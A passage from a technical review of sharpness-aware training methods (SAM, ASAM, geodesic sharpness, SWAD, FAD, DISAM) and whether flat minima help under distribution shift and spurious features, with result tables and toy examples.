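for every such $A$, then adaptive sharpness is the same at $w$ and at $Aw$. For the proof, write a perturbation of the rescaled weights as $A\delta$. The loss at $Aw + A\delta$ equals the loss at $w+\delta$, and by the condition on $T$ the size of $A\delta$ measured at $Aw$ equals the size of $\delta$ measured at $w$. The two maximisations are then the same problem.

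The theorem covers rescaling of both individual ReLU units and whole layers. It also covers normalisation layers, which bring their inputs to a standard scale and so cancel any common factor in the weights before them. But dividing each layer's perturbation by the norm of its weight matrix violates the theorem's condition, because one can still rescale individual units within the layer.

In practice the invariance is only approximate, because Kwon and colleagues add a small constant, 0.01 in their CIFAR experiments, to every diagonal entry of $T_w$ so that the perturbation can change weights that are exactly zero. With this constant, adaptive sharpness in the two-weight example is $1.02\rho^2$ at $(1,1)$, $1.11\rho^2$ at $(10, 0.1)$ and $2.5\rho^2$ at $(100, 0.01)$. The correction weakens for weights about as small as the constant.

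### The ASAM update

The perturbation comes from the same straight-line approximation as SAM's. Write $\delta = T_w u$, so that the constraint becomes $\|u\| \le \rho$. With $g$ for the gradient, the loss is approximately

$$L(w + T_w u) \approx L(w) + u^\top T_w g$$

Among all $u$ of length at most $\rho$, the best choice points along $T_w g$, which gives $u = \rho\,T_w g/\|T_w g\|$. Multiplying by $T_w$ gives the perturbation of the weights:

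$$\hat\delta = \rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,g}{\|T_w g\|}$$

The matrix $T_w$ is applied twice in computing $\hat\delta$, first because it changes which direction is steepest and then to convert the step back to ordinary weights. ASAM then takes the gradient at $w+\hat\delta$ and applies it to $w$, as SAM does. Since $T_w$ is diagonal, the extra computation is negligible.

Near $(10, 0.1)$ in the two-weight example, the gradient points almost entirely along $b$. SAM with a radius of 0.05 therefore applies nearly all its perturbation to $b$ and changes it by half. With the same radius, ASAM changes both weights by 3.5%.

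Kwon and colleagues built a toy problem in which this difference determines whether training works. The loss is $|w_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_2) - 0.04|$ and the weights start at $(0.3, 0.033)$. SAM with a radius of 0.05 never reaches a minimum. The loss rises as $w_2$ falls, so SAM's perturbation lowers $w_2$ by almost 0.05 and makes it negative. The ReLU then outputs zero, the gradient vanishes, and the weights stay where they are. ASAM changes each weight by a fraction $\rho/\sqrt2$ of its size, so it cannot flip a sign as long as $\rho$ is below $\sqrt2$, which is the limit that Kwon and colleagues give.

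From a better starting point, SAM reaches the curve of minima and then drifts along it towards $(0.2, 0.2)$, where ordinary sharpness is lowest. (Kwon and colleagues write that sharpness is "maximized" there, which must be a slip.) ASAM stops near the point where it first meets the curve, because adaptive sharpness is the same everywhere on the curve. All these minima give the same function, so SAM's drift does not improve the model.

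However, an invariant measure doesn't make the whole training process invariant. Opazo (2026) separates two requirements in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*: equivalent networks should get the same flatness value, and training on that value should change their predictions in the same way. For rescaling, ASAM meets the first requirement, apart from the small constant. It doesn't meet the second, because it rescales the perturbation but still applies an ordinary gradient step to the weights. In the two-weight example, one such step changes the product $ab$ in proportion to $a^2+b^2$, so the predictions move about fifty times as far near $(10, 0.1)$ as near $(1,1)$.

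Kwon and colleagues also adapt SAM's theoretical bound on the loss on new data, replacing the highest loss in the ball with the highest loss in the ellipsoid. The second term of their bound grows with $\|w\|^2/(\kappa^2\rho^2)$, where $\kappa$ is the small constant, so it still changes when the weights are rescaled. With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this ratio is also a hundred times as large as SAM's $\|w\|^2/\rho^2$ at a radius of 0.05, and SAM's bound was already too loose to be informative. The case for ASAM, like the case for SAM, therefore rests on experiments.

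### Why the radius is larger

Kwon and colleagues used a radius of 0.5 for ASAM and 0.05 for SAM on CIFAR-10, 1.0 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100, and 1.0 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The two radii have different units, because SAM's is a length in weight space and ASAM's is a relative change. If every weight had size 0.1, ASAM with a radius of 0.5 would be the same as SAM with a radius of 0.05.

When the weights differ in size, the length of ASAM's perturbation is $\rho$ times a weighted average of those sizes that emphasises the directions where the loss is steep. In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) similarly derive that the average change per weight is proportional to $\rho$ times the average entry of $T_w$, under the simplifying assumption that the scaled gradient points in a random direction. Since weights in trained networks are mostly well below 1 in size,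 ASAM needs a larger $\rho$ than SAM to perturb the network by the same amount.

The radius limits the relative changes of all weights together, not of each weight separately. With a radius of 0.5 and a million weights, the typical relative change is $0.5/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.05%. A good radius therefore depends on the number of weights. Ueno and colleagues remove up to 90% of the weights during training and multiply the radius by $1/\sqrt{1-s}$, where $s$ is the share removed, to keep the average perturbation from shrinking. At 90%, this factor is about 3.2.

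### Does adaptive sharpness track the generalisation gap?

The generalisation gap is a network's loss on new data minus its loss on the training data. Kwon and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness tracks this gap better than ordinary sharpness does. They set up 625 training runs on CIFAR-10, combining five values each of batch size, learning rate, weight decay (the penalty on large weights) and dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training). For the networks with training accuracy above 99%, they computed Kendall's rank correlation between each measure and the gap. This coefficient is 1 if a measure puts every pair of networks in the right order, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it puts every pair in the wrong order.

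| Settings that vary | Sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0.174 | 0.636 |
| Batch size only | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Learning rate only | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Weight decay only | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Dropout only | 0.102 | −0.092 |

Over all the networks, adaptive sharpness orders about 82% of pairs correctly, compared with about 59% for ordinary sharpness. Nearly all of the improvement comes from weight decay. The two measures do about equally well with the other three settings, and neither is of much use for dropout.

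This is roughly what we would expect from the rescaling objection. Stronger weight decay makes the weights smaller, and halving the weights before a normalisation layer quadruples their curvature without changing the function. A network trained with strong weight decay can therefore look sharper and still generalise better, which would explain the negative correlation. Adaptive sharpness corrects for the scale of the weights, as intended, but the table gives little evidence that it captures anything else about generalisation.

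These correlations are also somewhat inflated, because Kwon and colleagues chose the radius for each measure that gave the highest correlation on these same networks. The best radius for ordinary sharpness was 0.00001, 5,000 times smaller than the one SAM uses in training, while the best for adaptive sharpness was 0.5, the same as in training. All the networks had the same architecture. The test images came from the training distribution, so the experiment doesn't show whether adaptive sharpness predicts accuracy under distribution shift.

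### Accuracy against SAM

Kwon and colleagues then compared ASAM with SAM and SGD on eight networks. Most of the figures below are averages over five runs. SGD ran for twice as many epochs because each of its steps takes less computation.

| Dataset and network | SGD | SAM | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 68.70% | 69.84% | 70.60% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 69.76% | 71.06% | 71.40% |
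| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 73.12% | 75.16% | 75.86% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19-BN | 71.80% | 73.52% | 75.80% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt29-32x4d | 79.76% | 81.48% | 82.30% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-2 | 75.28% | 77.25% | 77.54% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 81.56% | 83.42% | 83.68% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-272 | 88.91% | 89.36% | 89.90% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.79% | 76.39% | 76.63% |

ASAM scores higher than SAM in every row, typically by about half a point. The VGG result is the least reliable, because one of the five runs failed completely for each method. On CIFAR-10, ASAM also beat SAM with all eight networks, usually by 0.2 to 0.5 points. In German-to-English translation with a transformer, ASAM scored 35.02 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. SAM scored 34.78, slightly below the ordinary optimiser's 34.86.

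Two choices in the image experiments make the comparison between ASAM and SAM less convincing. Kwon and colleagues searched a wide range for a good ASAM radius, but on CIFAR they took SAM's radius from Foret and colleagues without a new search. Tuning SAM too might have closed part of a half-point gap. Kwon and colleagues also report each run's highest test accuracy, which can't be identified without the test labels.

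The second choice probably matters most in their experiments with wrong labels. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were noisy, SGD reached 68.4%, SAM 69.9% and ASAM only 67.7%. At noise levels from 20% to 60%, ASAM was slightly better than SAM. SGD had done far worse in a similar experiment by Foret and colleagues, where SAM beat it by more than 50 points. SGD probably did better here because networks tend to fit the correct labels first and the wrong ones later, so it reaches its best accuracy before the wrong labels reduce it. If so, stopping SGD early would also give much of SAM's advantage on noisy labels.

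### ASAM since 2021

ASAM's lead over SAM has mostly disappeared in later comparisons. In the 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues, ASAM was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100 but no better on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

ASAM has nonetheless become a common choice. *TransGeo* (2022) used it to train a transformer that works out where a photograph was taken by matching it to images from another viewpoint. The paper's stated reason was that weight scales vary dramatically inside transformers, so a measure that ignores scale should suit them. Ueno and colleagues use ASAM as the standard optimiser for the methods they compare with their own, with the original radius of 0.5 and constant of 0.01. ASAM also combines easily with other training objectives, including group DRO, because it changes only the point at which the gradient is taken.

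Other researchers have also changed the permitted region. *SAMSON* (2022) scales the perturbation by a different normalisation of the weights. *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) describes Riemannian SAM as a further generalisation that lets the user choose any smoothly varying rule for measuring distance in weight space. ASAM's relative distance is one such rule, and the difficulty is choosing one that fits the network.

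### Symmetries that ASAM leaves uncorrected

Rescaling is only one way to change a network's weights without changing its function. In most classifiers, the final layer has one row of weights per class, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row changes every score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Opazo shows that this shift can make a related measure, a common approximation to "relative flatness", arbitrarily large.

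Element-wise adaptive sharpness has the same defect. The shift can make the final-layer weights very large, and the permitted perturbations grow with them. The shift doesn't affect ordinary sharpness, because its permitted perturbations don't depend on the weights. Kwon and colleagues knew of a similar problem with biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, and left them out of the normalisation.

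Transformers have a much larger set of symmetries. An attention layer scores how strongly each part of the input should draw on each other part, and these scores depend on the weight matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ by $W_Q M$ and $W_K$ by $W_K (M^{-1})^\top$ leaves this product unchanged. A 64-by-64 $M$ has 4,096 free entries. ASAM corrects for diagonal matrices $M$, which only rescale the columns, but generally not for those that mix them.

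In a slightly larger version of the two-weight example, $p$ and $q$ are vectors with two entries each, and the loss is $\tfrac12(p^\top q - 1)^2$. Rotating both vectors by the same angle leaves $p^\top q$ unchanged. With $p = q = (1, 0)$, adaptive sharpness is $\rho^2$ to second order. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both vectors are $(0.71, 0.71)$ and adaptive sharpness is $\tfrac12\rho^2$. Ordinary sharpness is $\rho^2$ in both cases, so correcting for scale has made the measure depend on a rotation that doesn't affect ordinary sharpness.

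da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, propose a measure that accounts for whole families of symmetries. They treat all weight settings that a symmetry connects as a single point. They then need a metric, meaning a rule for the length of a small step at each setting of the weights, that gives the same lengths at equivalent settings. Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a distance $\rho$ by this metric:

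$$\max_{\|\xi\|_w \le \rho} L\big(\gamma_\xi(1)\big) - L(w)$$

Here $\xi$ is a direction with no component along the symmetry, $\|\xi\|_w$ is its length under the metric at $w$, and $\gamma_\xi$ is the geodesic that leaves $w$ in that direction. A geodesic is the metric's equivalent of a straight line, and it usually looks curved in the original weights. ASAM changes how one measures the length of a perturbation but still moves the weights in a straight line.

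For $f(x) = abx$, a suitable metric measures the relative changes in $a$ and $b$. Moving along its geodesics multiplies the weights instead of adding to them, so the perturbed weights are $ae^u$ and $be^v$. Geodesic sharpness is then $\tfrac12(e^{\sqrt2\rho}-1)^2$ at every minimum. Replacing $e^u$ and $e^v$ with their first-order approximations, $1+u$ and $1+v$, gives adaptive sharpness. Da Silva and colleagues found more generally that existing adaptive measures are first-order approximations to geodesic sharpness. In this example, the two measures agree closely at small radii, but at $\rho = 0.5$ geodesic sharpness is 0.53 and adaptive sharpness is 0.35.

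Dinh and colleagues also made a broader objection: the same model can be described with different variables, and correcting for symmetries does not remove the effect this has on sharpness. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, and we train $s$ instead, where $w = s^3$. The best prediction is the same, but the curvature at the minimum rises from 1 to 9, and adaptive sharpness also rises ninefold. Comparing the flatness of two networks therefore means little unless both use the same parametrisation.

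## The view that flat minima protect against distribution shift

The main argument that flat minima protect against distribution shift is geometric. The training loss and the test loss are different functions of the same weights because they are computed on different data. Suppose a change in the data moves the loss surface sideways without changing its shape. The weights at the training minimum are then no longer at the minimum of the test loss, and how much the loss increases depends on how steeply the surface rises around the minimum.

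With a single weight, let the training loss be $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ and the test loss $\tfrac12\lambda(w-d)^2$. Training ends at $w=0$, where the test loss is $\tfrac12\lambda d^2$. If the test minimum lies 0.5 away, the test loss is 0.125 with a curvature of 1 and 2.5 with a curvature of 20. With many weights, the displacement $d$ is a vector and the test loss is $\tfrac12 d^\top H d$, which is at most $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|d\|^2$. Lowering $\lambda_{\max}$ therefore limits the test loss whatever the direction of the displacement, so a method can do it without test data.

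Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, credit this argument to earlier work on averaging weights. They also conjecture that flatness matters more under domain shift than on ordinary test data, because the loss surface moves further. In the example, the increase in loss grows with the square of the displacement. The increase is smaller at the flat minimum, by about 0.024 if the displacement is 0.05 and by 2.375 if it is 0.5.

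The argument assumes that the displacement is the same length for flat and sharp minima, but the rescaling objection shows that this assumption can be false. If we train $s = 2w$ instead of $w$, the curvature falls from 20 to 5, but the displacement grows from 0.5 to 1 and the loss still rises by 2.5. A flatter minimum protects against the shift only if the displacement does not grow enough to cancel the lower curvature.

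### The bound under domain shift

Cha and colleagues support the argument with a theorem about domain generalisation, the task of training on several domains and testing on one that is absent from training. For a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$:

$$L_T(w) < \max_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma} L(w+\delta) + \frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T) + \max_{k\le N}\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\varepsilon)}{m}}$$

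The left side is the expected loss on the test domain $T$. The first term on the right is SAM's objective with $\gamma$ in place of $\rho$, and it is the term that flatness controls.

The second term averages the divergence between the test domain $T$ and each of the $I$ training domains $D_i$. $\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images. The second term doesn't depend on the weights, so no training method can reduce it.

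The third term is a sampling error for $m$ training examples. $N$ is the number of pieces of size $\gamma$ needed to cover the weight space, and $v_k$ is the VC dimension of piece $k$, a measure of how many different labellings its networks can produce. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the number of pieces and the sampling error, but it also raises the first term unless the minimum is flat.

The bound guarantees nothing, because it exceeds the highest possible loss, which is 1. No image is both a photograph and a sketch, so the divergence between those domains is 2 and the second term alone reaches 1. The third term is much larger. Cha and colleagues train a network with about 23 million weights on datasets as small as 9,991 images. Even if the weight space is only three times as wide as $\gamma$, $\ln N$ is about 25 million and adds about 50 to the bound. They acknowledge that the third term also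 goes to infinity as $\gamma$ goes to zero, although ordinary training corresponds to $\gamma=0$. The theorem shows where flatness could enter a bound on the loss in a new domain, but it doesn't establish that a flatter network does better there.

In *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) divide the input space into cells and study how much the loss can vary within each one. A shift that moves examples only within their cells adds nothing to the distance term of their bound. For networks with one hidden layer of fixed random units, they prove an upper bound on this variation in terms of a form of sharpness, the trace of the Hessian times the squared length of the weight vector. A slightly darker copy of a duck photograph may stay in the same cell as the original, but photographs of a duck on a lawn and a duck on water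 share a cell only if the cells are so large that the loss can vary widely within them.

### Averaging weights to find flat regions

SWAD (Stochastic Weight Averaging Densely) averages the weights a network passes through during training to find flat regions. Suppose the training loss is zero for $w$ between −1 and 1 and rises steeply outside. Training may stop at $w=0.9$, near the edge of this basin. If the test basin lies 0.5 further left, it spans −1.5 to 0.5, so 0.9 is outside it. But if training passed through 0.9, −0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, the average would be 0.1, which is inside both basins. The Hessian is zero at both 0.9 and 0.1, so it doesn't distinguish them, but sharpness within a radius of 0.5 does, because the training loss rises within that distance of 0.9 and stays zero around 0.1.

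The older method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), averages a few sets of weights, usually fewer than ten, from late in training. SWAD makes two changes:

- It includes the weights from every iteration, because a handful of points gives a poor estimate of the centre of a basin with millions of dimensions.
- It uses the validation loss to choose when to start and stop. Averaging starts at the first value that the next two fail to improve on, and it stops once the loss has stayed well above that value (30% above it on most datasets) for six measurements. This leaves out weights from before the network has learned the task and from after it has begun to overfit.

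Cha and colleagues tested SWAD on DomainBed, a benchmark in which models are trained on all but one domain of a dataset and tested on the one left out, with each domain left out in turn. The domains in PACS are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. In TerraIncognita, they are places where fixed cameras photograph wild animals. DomainBed was already known for the finding that ERM did about as well as methods designed for domain shift. The table gives accuracy on the left-out domain.

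| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, published figures | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| ERM, re-run | 84.2% | 77.3% | 67.6% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| SAM | 85.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 64.5% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| SAM with SWAD | 87.1% | 78.5% | 69.9% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 65.5% |

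Cha and colleagues report that SWAD gains 3.6 points over the published ERM figures. Their own ERM run scored higher than those figures, mostly because they trained three times as long on DomainNet, and SWAD's gain over that run is 2.7 points. The same change of baseline reduces SAM's average gain from 1.2 points to 0.3. That average includes gains of about two points on each of three datasets and a loss of 4.5 on TerraIncognita.

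A separate comparison on PACS supports the flatness explanation. CutMix, which trains on images pasted together from two others, raised accuracy on the training domains from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered it on the domain left out of training from 85.3% to 83.8%, so better generalisation within the training domains did not ensure better accuracy on a new one. Accuracy on the left-out domain instead rose with flatness, from 85.3% for ERM, which found the sharpest minima, to 85.5% for SAM, 85.9% for SWA and 87.1% for SWAD, which found the flattest. But SAM's gain over ERM was not statistically significant, and four methods on one dataset are weak evidence.

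Averaging many networks into one may also help by cancelling some of their individual errors, which is unrelated to flatness. Cha and colleagues give a similar explanation for why SAM with SWAD does worse than SWAD alone, suggesting that SAM makes the averaged weights less diverse. If diversity matters that much, flatness explains at most part of SWAD's success.

One of their tests, the background challenge, comes closer to spurious features because it puts objects on backgrounds chosen to mislead a classifier. Accuracy on it was low with both methods, rising from 8.7% with ERM to 11.8% with SWAD, while accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.5% to 77.0%.

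### Flatter optimisers for domain shift

In *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) propose FAD, which penalises both SAM's sharpness and $\rho$ times the largest gradient norm within distance $\rho$. At a minimum where the loss is quadratic, these penalties equal $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\rho^2$ and $\lambda_{\max}\rho^2$, so they carry the same information. They differ on uneven surfaces. For example, if the radius reaches into a neighbouring basin, the highest loss within it may be modest even though the surface between the basins is steep. FAD approximates both penalties with four gradients per step, and training took about three times as long as with Adam, the usual optimiser on DomainBed.

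Over the five DomainBed datasets and a sixth, NICO++, average accuracy was 65.6% with Adam, 66.4% with SAM and 67.6% with FAD. The largest gain was on PACS, where Zhang, Xu and colleagues also measured curvature:

| Optimiser | Largest eigenvalue on PACS | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 131.25 | 84.2% |
| SAM | 1.76 | 85.3% |
| FAD | 0.70 | 88.2% |

The flatness view predicts the order of the three optimisers but not the sizes of the gaps between them. A displacement of 0.5 along the steepest direction would raise the loss by 16.4 for Adam, 0.22 for SAM and 0.09 for FAD. Almost all the benefit should therefore come from replacing Adam with SAM, yet replacing SAM with FAD improved accuracy more. The displacement may lie mostly in other directions, and the eigenvalues come from only one of the four choices of test domain, but $\lambda_{\max}$ alone doesn't explain FAD's advantage.

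FAD also has a generalisation bound, which contains a discrepancy between training and test data similar to the divergence in SWAD's bound. Zhang, Xu and colleagues say that training cannot reduce this term, and list this as one of their method's limitations. When they re-ran SWAD with Adam, its average accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets was 65.3%, against 66.9% in the original paper. This was still two points above their ERM baseline, so weight averaging helped in a second set of experiments too, but by less.

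Domain-Inspired SAM (DISAM) starts from the poor result on TerraIncognita. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts*, argue that SAM perturbs the weights in the wrong direction when the network learns some domains faster than others. The gradient of the average loss comes mostly from the domains that the network has learned least, so the perturbation hardly tests for sharpness in the rest. DISAM gives domain $i$ the following weight when it computes the perturbation:

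$$\frac{n_i}{n} - \frac{2\beta}{M}\left(L_i - \bar L\right)$$

Here $n_i/n$ is the domain's share of the data, $M$ the number of domains, $L_i$ the domain's loss, $\bar L$ the average of these losses and $\beta$ a constant, 0.1 by default. With three equally large domains and losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the weights are 0.353, 0.347 and 0.300. Group DRO instead gives more weight to groups with a high loss. The two methods don't conflict, because group DRO changes the objective, while DISAM changes only the point at which training takes the gradient.

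DISAM averaged 66.4% on DomainBed, compared with 64.5% for SAM. On TerraIncognita, DISAM reached 47.9%, ERM 46.1% and SAM 43.3%. On new images from TerraIncognita's training domains, DISAM reached 94.8%, ERM 93.6% and SAM 88.9%. SAM's poor result on TerraIncognita seems to come at least partly from failing to learn the training domains, so it is weak evidence about whether flatness carries over to new ones. The result may also be unstable, since SAM beat Adam on the same dataset in the FAD experiments, by 45.7% to 44.4%.

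The accuracies reported for ImageNet-trained networks have since been surpassed. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and it averaged 70.2% on the five datasets without further training, which is already above SWAD's figure. Fine-tuning a CLIP model with one existing method gave 77.9%. Adding SAM lowered this to 76.9%, while adding DISAM raised it to 78.8%. The starting model therefore mattered far more than the optimiser, and plain SAM did not reliably help.

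### Data augmentation and small changes to the input

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, connect flatness to data augmentation, or training on altered copies of images. They argue that a small change to an input has the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights. If augmentation keeps the loss low throughout a neighbourhood of each image, the loss should also stay low in a neighbourhood of the weights. They combine this argument with SWAD's bound to conclude that such augmentation helps under distribution shift.

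The model $f(x) = wx$ illustrates the equivalence. With $w = 2$ and $x = 1$, raising the input by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the weight by 0.2. With $x = 0.5$, the same input change is equivalent to raising the weight by 0.4. The equivalent weight change therefore depends on the example, but the displaced-surface argument requires a single displacement for all examples.

Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DGSAM*, use a similar equivalence between domains. For two domains $i$ and $j$, there is a perturbation $v$ such that $L_i(w) = L_j(w+v)$. This only matches two loss values. The perturbation could be very long and could differ at every $w$, so the equality doesn't show that one loss surface is a displaced copy of the other.

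Yoo and Yoon tested five augmentation methods. Lower values are better in the first two columns, and higher values in the last two.

| Training | Sharpness, CIFAR-100 | Error on corrupted CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, PACS | Accuracy, OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 8.98 | 59.1% | 79.8% | 68.2% |
| AugMix | 8.35 | 42.6% | 82.1% | 68.5% |
| RandAugment | 7.95 | 46.6% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| PixMix | 8.00 | 35.1% | 79.5% | 63.7% |
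| DeepAugment | 13.49 | 62.3% | 64.4% | 44.7% |
| StyleAug | 42.82 | 70.9% | 83.7% | 64.5% |

The three augmentation methods that produce some images close to the originals gave flatter networks than ERM and lower error on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. The two that produce none gave sharper networks and higher error. However, augmentation also trains the network on distorted images, which could lower the error even if flatness has no effect.

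The link is weaker under domain shift. StyleAug did best on PACS although it produces no images near the originals, and PixMix did worse than ERM on both datasets. StyleAug changes an image's style but keeps its content, and the PACS domains differ mainly in style, so it probably teaches the network to ignore those differences. The domain-shift results matter more for spurious features than the results on blur and noise, because replacing a bird's background is a large change to the image.

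### When only the group shares change

The premise of the displaced-surface argument is false under subpopulation shift, because each group's loss surface stays where it is and only the groups' weights in the total loss change.

A flat minimum of the training loss can then have a very high loss on a small group. Suppose the common examples have the loss $\tfrac12 w^2$ and a rare group, making up 1.2% of the data, has the loss $25(w-0.5)^2$. The average loss is lowest at about $w = 0.19$, where it is 0.05 and has a curvature of only 1.6, but the rare group's loss there is 2.4. For the argument to hold here, the minimum must be low and flat for every group.

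Large networks usually meet the first half of this requirement on the training images and make their errors on new images from the same groups. The displaced surface therefore matters again within each group, where the loss on the few training examples differs from the loss on the whole group. In simple statistical models, the squared displacement is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so it would be about 62 times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Flatness would help most in the smallest group, which is the best argument for the view under subpopulation shift.

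But the flatness has to be in that group's own loss. If every group's loss is at a minimum, none of the group Hessians has a negative eigenvalue, and since $H = \sum_g p_g H_g$,

$$\lambda_{\max}(H_g) \le \frac{\lambda_{\max}(H)}{p_g}$$

With three equally common domains, the curvature of one domain's loss can be at most three times that of the average loss. For waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the data, it can be up to 86 times. Cha and colleagues put 32 images from each domain into every batch, so their experiments were close to the first, more favourable case. Their success is little evidence of how flat minima affect a group as small as waterbirds on land.

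The average loss can be even more misleading when the groups are not all at a minimum. Song and colleagues describe "fake flat minima", where two domains have steep losses whose slopes cancel out in the average. For example, the average of $10|w+1|$ and $10|w-1|$ is exactly 10 everywhere between −1 and 1. At $w=0$, a step of 0.1 leaves the average unchanged but raises one domain's loss by 1. In a similar toy problem with two weights, both SGD and SAM ended up in the fake flat region. Song and colleagues also plotted the loss around a network trained with SAM on PACS, and found that the total loss was flat but the individual domains' losses were sharp.

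The generalisation bounds do not solve the problem, because they account for a change in group shares through a divergence term, which measures the distance between training and test data. In SWAD's bound, this term is 0.48 for a test set in which the Waterbirds groups are equally common. It is 0.99 for a test set containing only waterbirds on land, so the bound can hold even if the network misclassifies nearly all of them, however flat its minimum is.

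Defenders of the view respond by seeking flatness in each domain or group separately. Song and colleagues perturb the weights along the gradient of one domain after another, so that the final perturbation raises the loss in all of them. They report that this lowers the sharpness of the individual domains and improves accuracy on DomainBed. *DASM* (2026) applies the same idea to detecting hidden messages in voice calls, and reports that earlier methods left some domains much sharper than others. For subpopulation shift, *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) proposes ASGDRO, which looks for a minimum that is flat for all groups. The researchers say they knew of no earlier work connecting flatness with this kind of shift.

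These answers repair the argument, but they require knowing which domain or group each training example belongs to. SAM and ASAM were appealing for spurious features because they do without such labels. Flatness in every group is also not enough. A network that classifies by background alone can have a perfectly flat loss on waterbirds on land while misclassifying all of them.

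## The view that SAM helps by balancing features, not by flatness

Other researchers attribute SAM's benefits to its effect on which features a network learns, rather than to flatness. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, make the most detailed case. They argue that SAM suppresses the features a network has already learned well, which gives the network a chance to learn the others. If they are right, SAM could help with spurious features even if flat minima do not.

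### What probes find in the features

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen network's internal features to test what they encode. To measure how well a network encodes the background in Waterbirds, Springer and colleagues trained a probe to tell water from land. They used images in which bird and background were unrelated, so the probe could not succeed by detecting the bird instead. The probe error for the background is the probe's error on new images of the same kind.

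They compared SGD and SAM on four datasets in which two features predict the training label. CIFAR-MNIST stacks digits on photographs of aeroplanes and cars, much like the images of Shah and colleagues. FMNIST-MNIST pairs digits with small pictures of clothing. For CelebA and Waterbirds, training started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet classification. The "easy" feature in each dataset is the one with the lower probe error under SGD. The figures are averages over four runs.

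| Dataset | Feature | Probe error, SGD | Probe error, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour (easy) | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| CelebA | Gender (hard) | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Bird type (easy) | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Waterbirds | Background (hard) | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit (easy) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Photograph (hard) | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Digit (easy) | 5.8% | 0.3% |
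| FMNIST-MNIST | Clothing (hard) | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM's probe error was lower than SGD's for seven of the eight features and the same for the other. The result for gender in CelebA is solid, because the drop of 5.8 points is more than five times the standard deviation between runs. The result for the Waterbirds background is much weaker, because the drop is only 2.1 points and the SAM runs alone have a standard deviation of 2.0. SAM also had an advantage in tuning, since Springer and colleagues tried four learning rates for SGD on these two datasets but combined the same four with several perturbation radii for SAM.

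The hard features in CelebA and Waterbirds are gender and background, which are usually called spurious. SGD learned the core feature better, probably because the training labels follow it exactly, so SAM had no neglected core feature to recover. Every image labelled "blond" shows blond hair, whereas gender matches the label only most of the time. SAM improved the encoding of both features, and on CelebA the encoding of gender improved the most.

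Springer and colleagues count this as a success. They want features that will serve whatever task comes next, which could be recognising the background, so they do not single out any feature as spurious. Someone who wants a reliable bird classifier should welcome the better encoding of birds, but has no obvious use for a better encoding of backgrounds. Better probe results do not by themselves show that the classifier relies less on the background.

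"Balancing" also describes only some of these results. On CelebA, the gap between the two probe errors shrank from 10.0 points to 6.4, but on Waterbirds it grew from 10.1 to 11.9 because the feature that was already better encoded improved more.

On CIFAR-MNIST, a probe on an SGD network classified the photographs with 87.3% accuracy, whereas Shah and colleagues found that their networks' output did not depend on the photograph. A network can therefore encode a feature that has no effect on its output, which helps to explain why last-layer retraining can succeed. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from features that even an untrained network has, since random features often separate aeroplanes from cars better than chance.

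Springer and colleagues also tested three DomainBed datasets. They trained on all but one domain, then trained a probe on labelled images from the left-out domain. SAM did better than SGD on all three datasets, with gains ranging from 0.3 to 2.8 points on VLCS. These figures are not comparable with the usual DomainBed accuracies, which are measured without any training on the left-out domain. The results show that SAM's features are easier to adapt to a new domain when labels are available there.

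### A toy task with a line and a spiral

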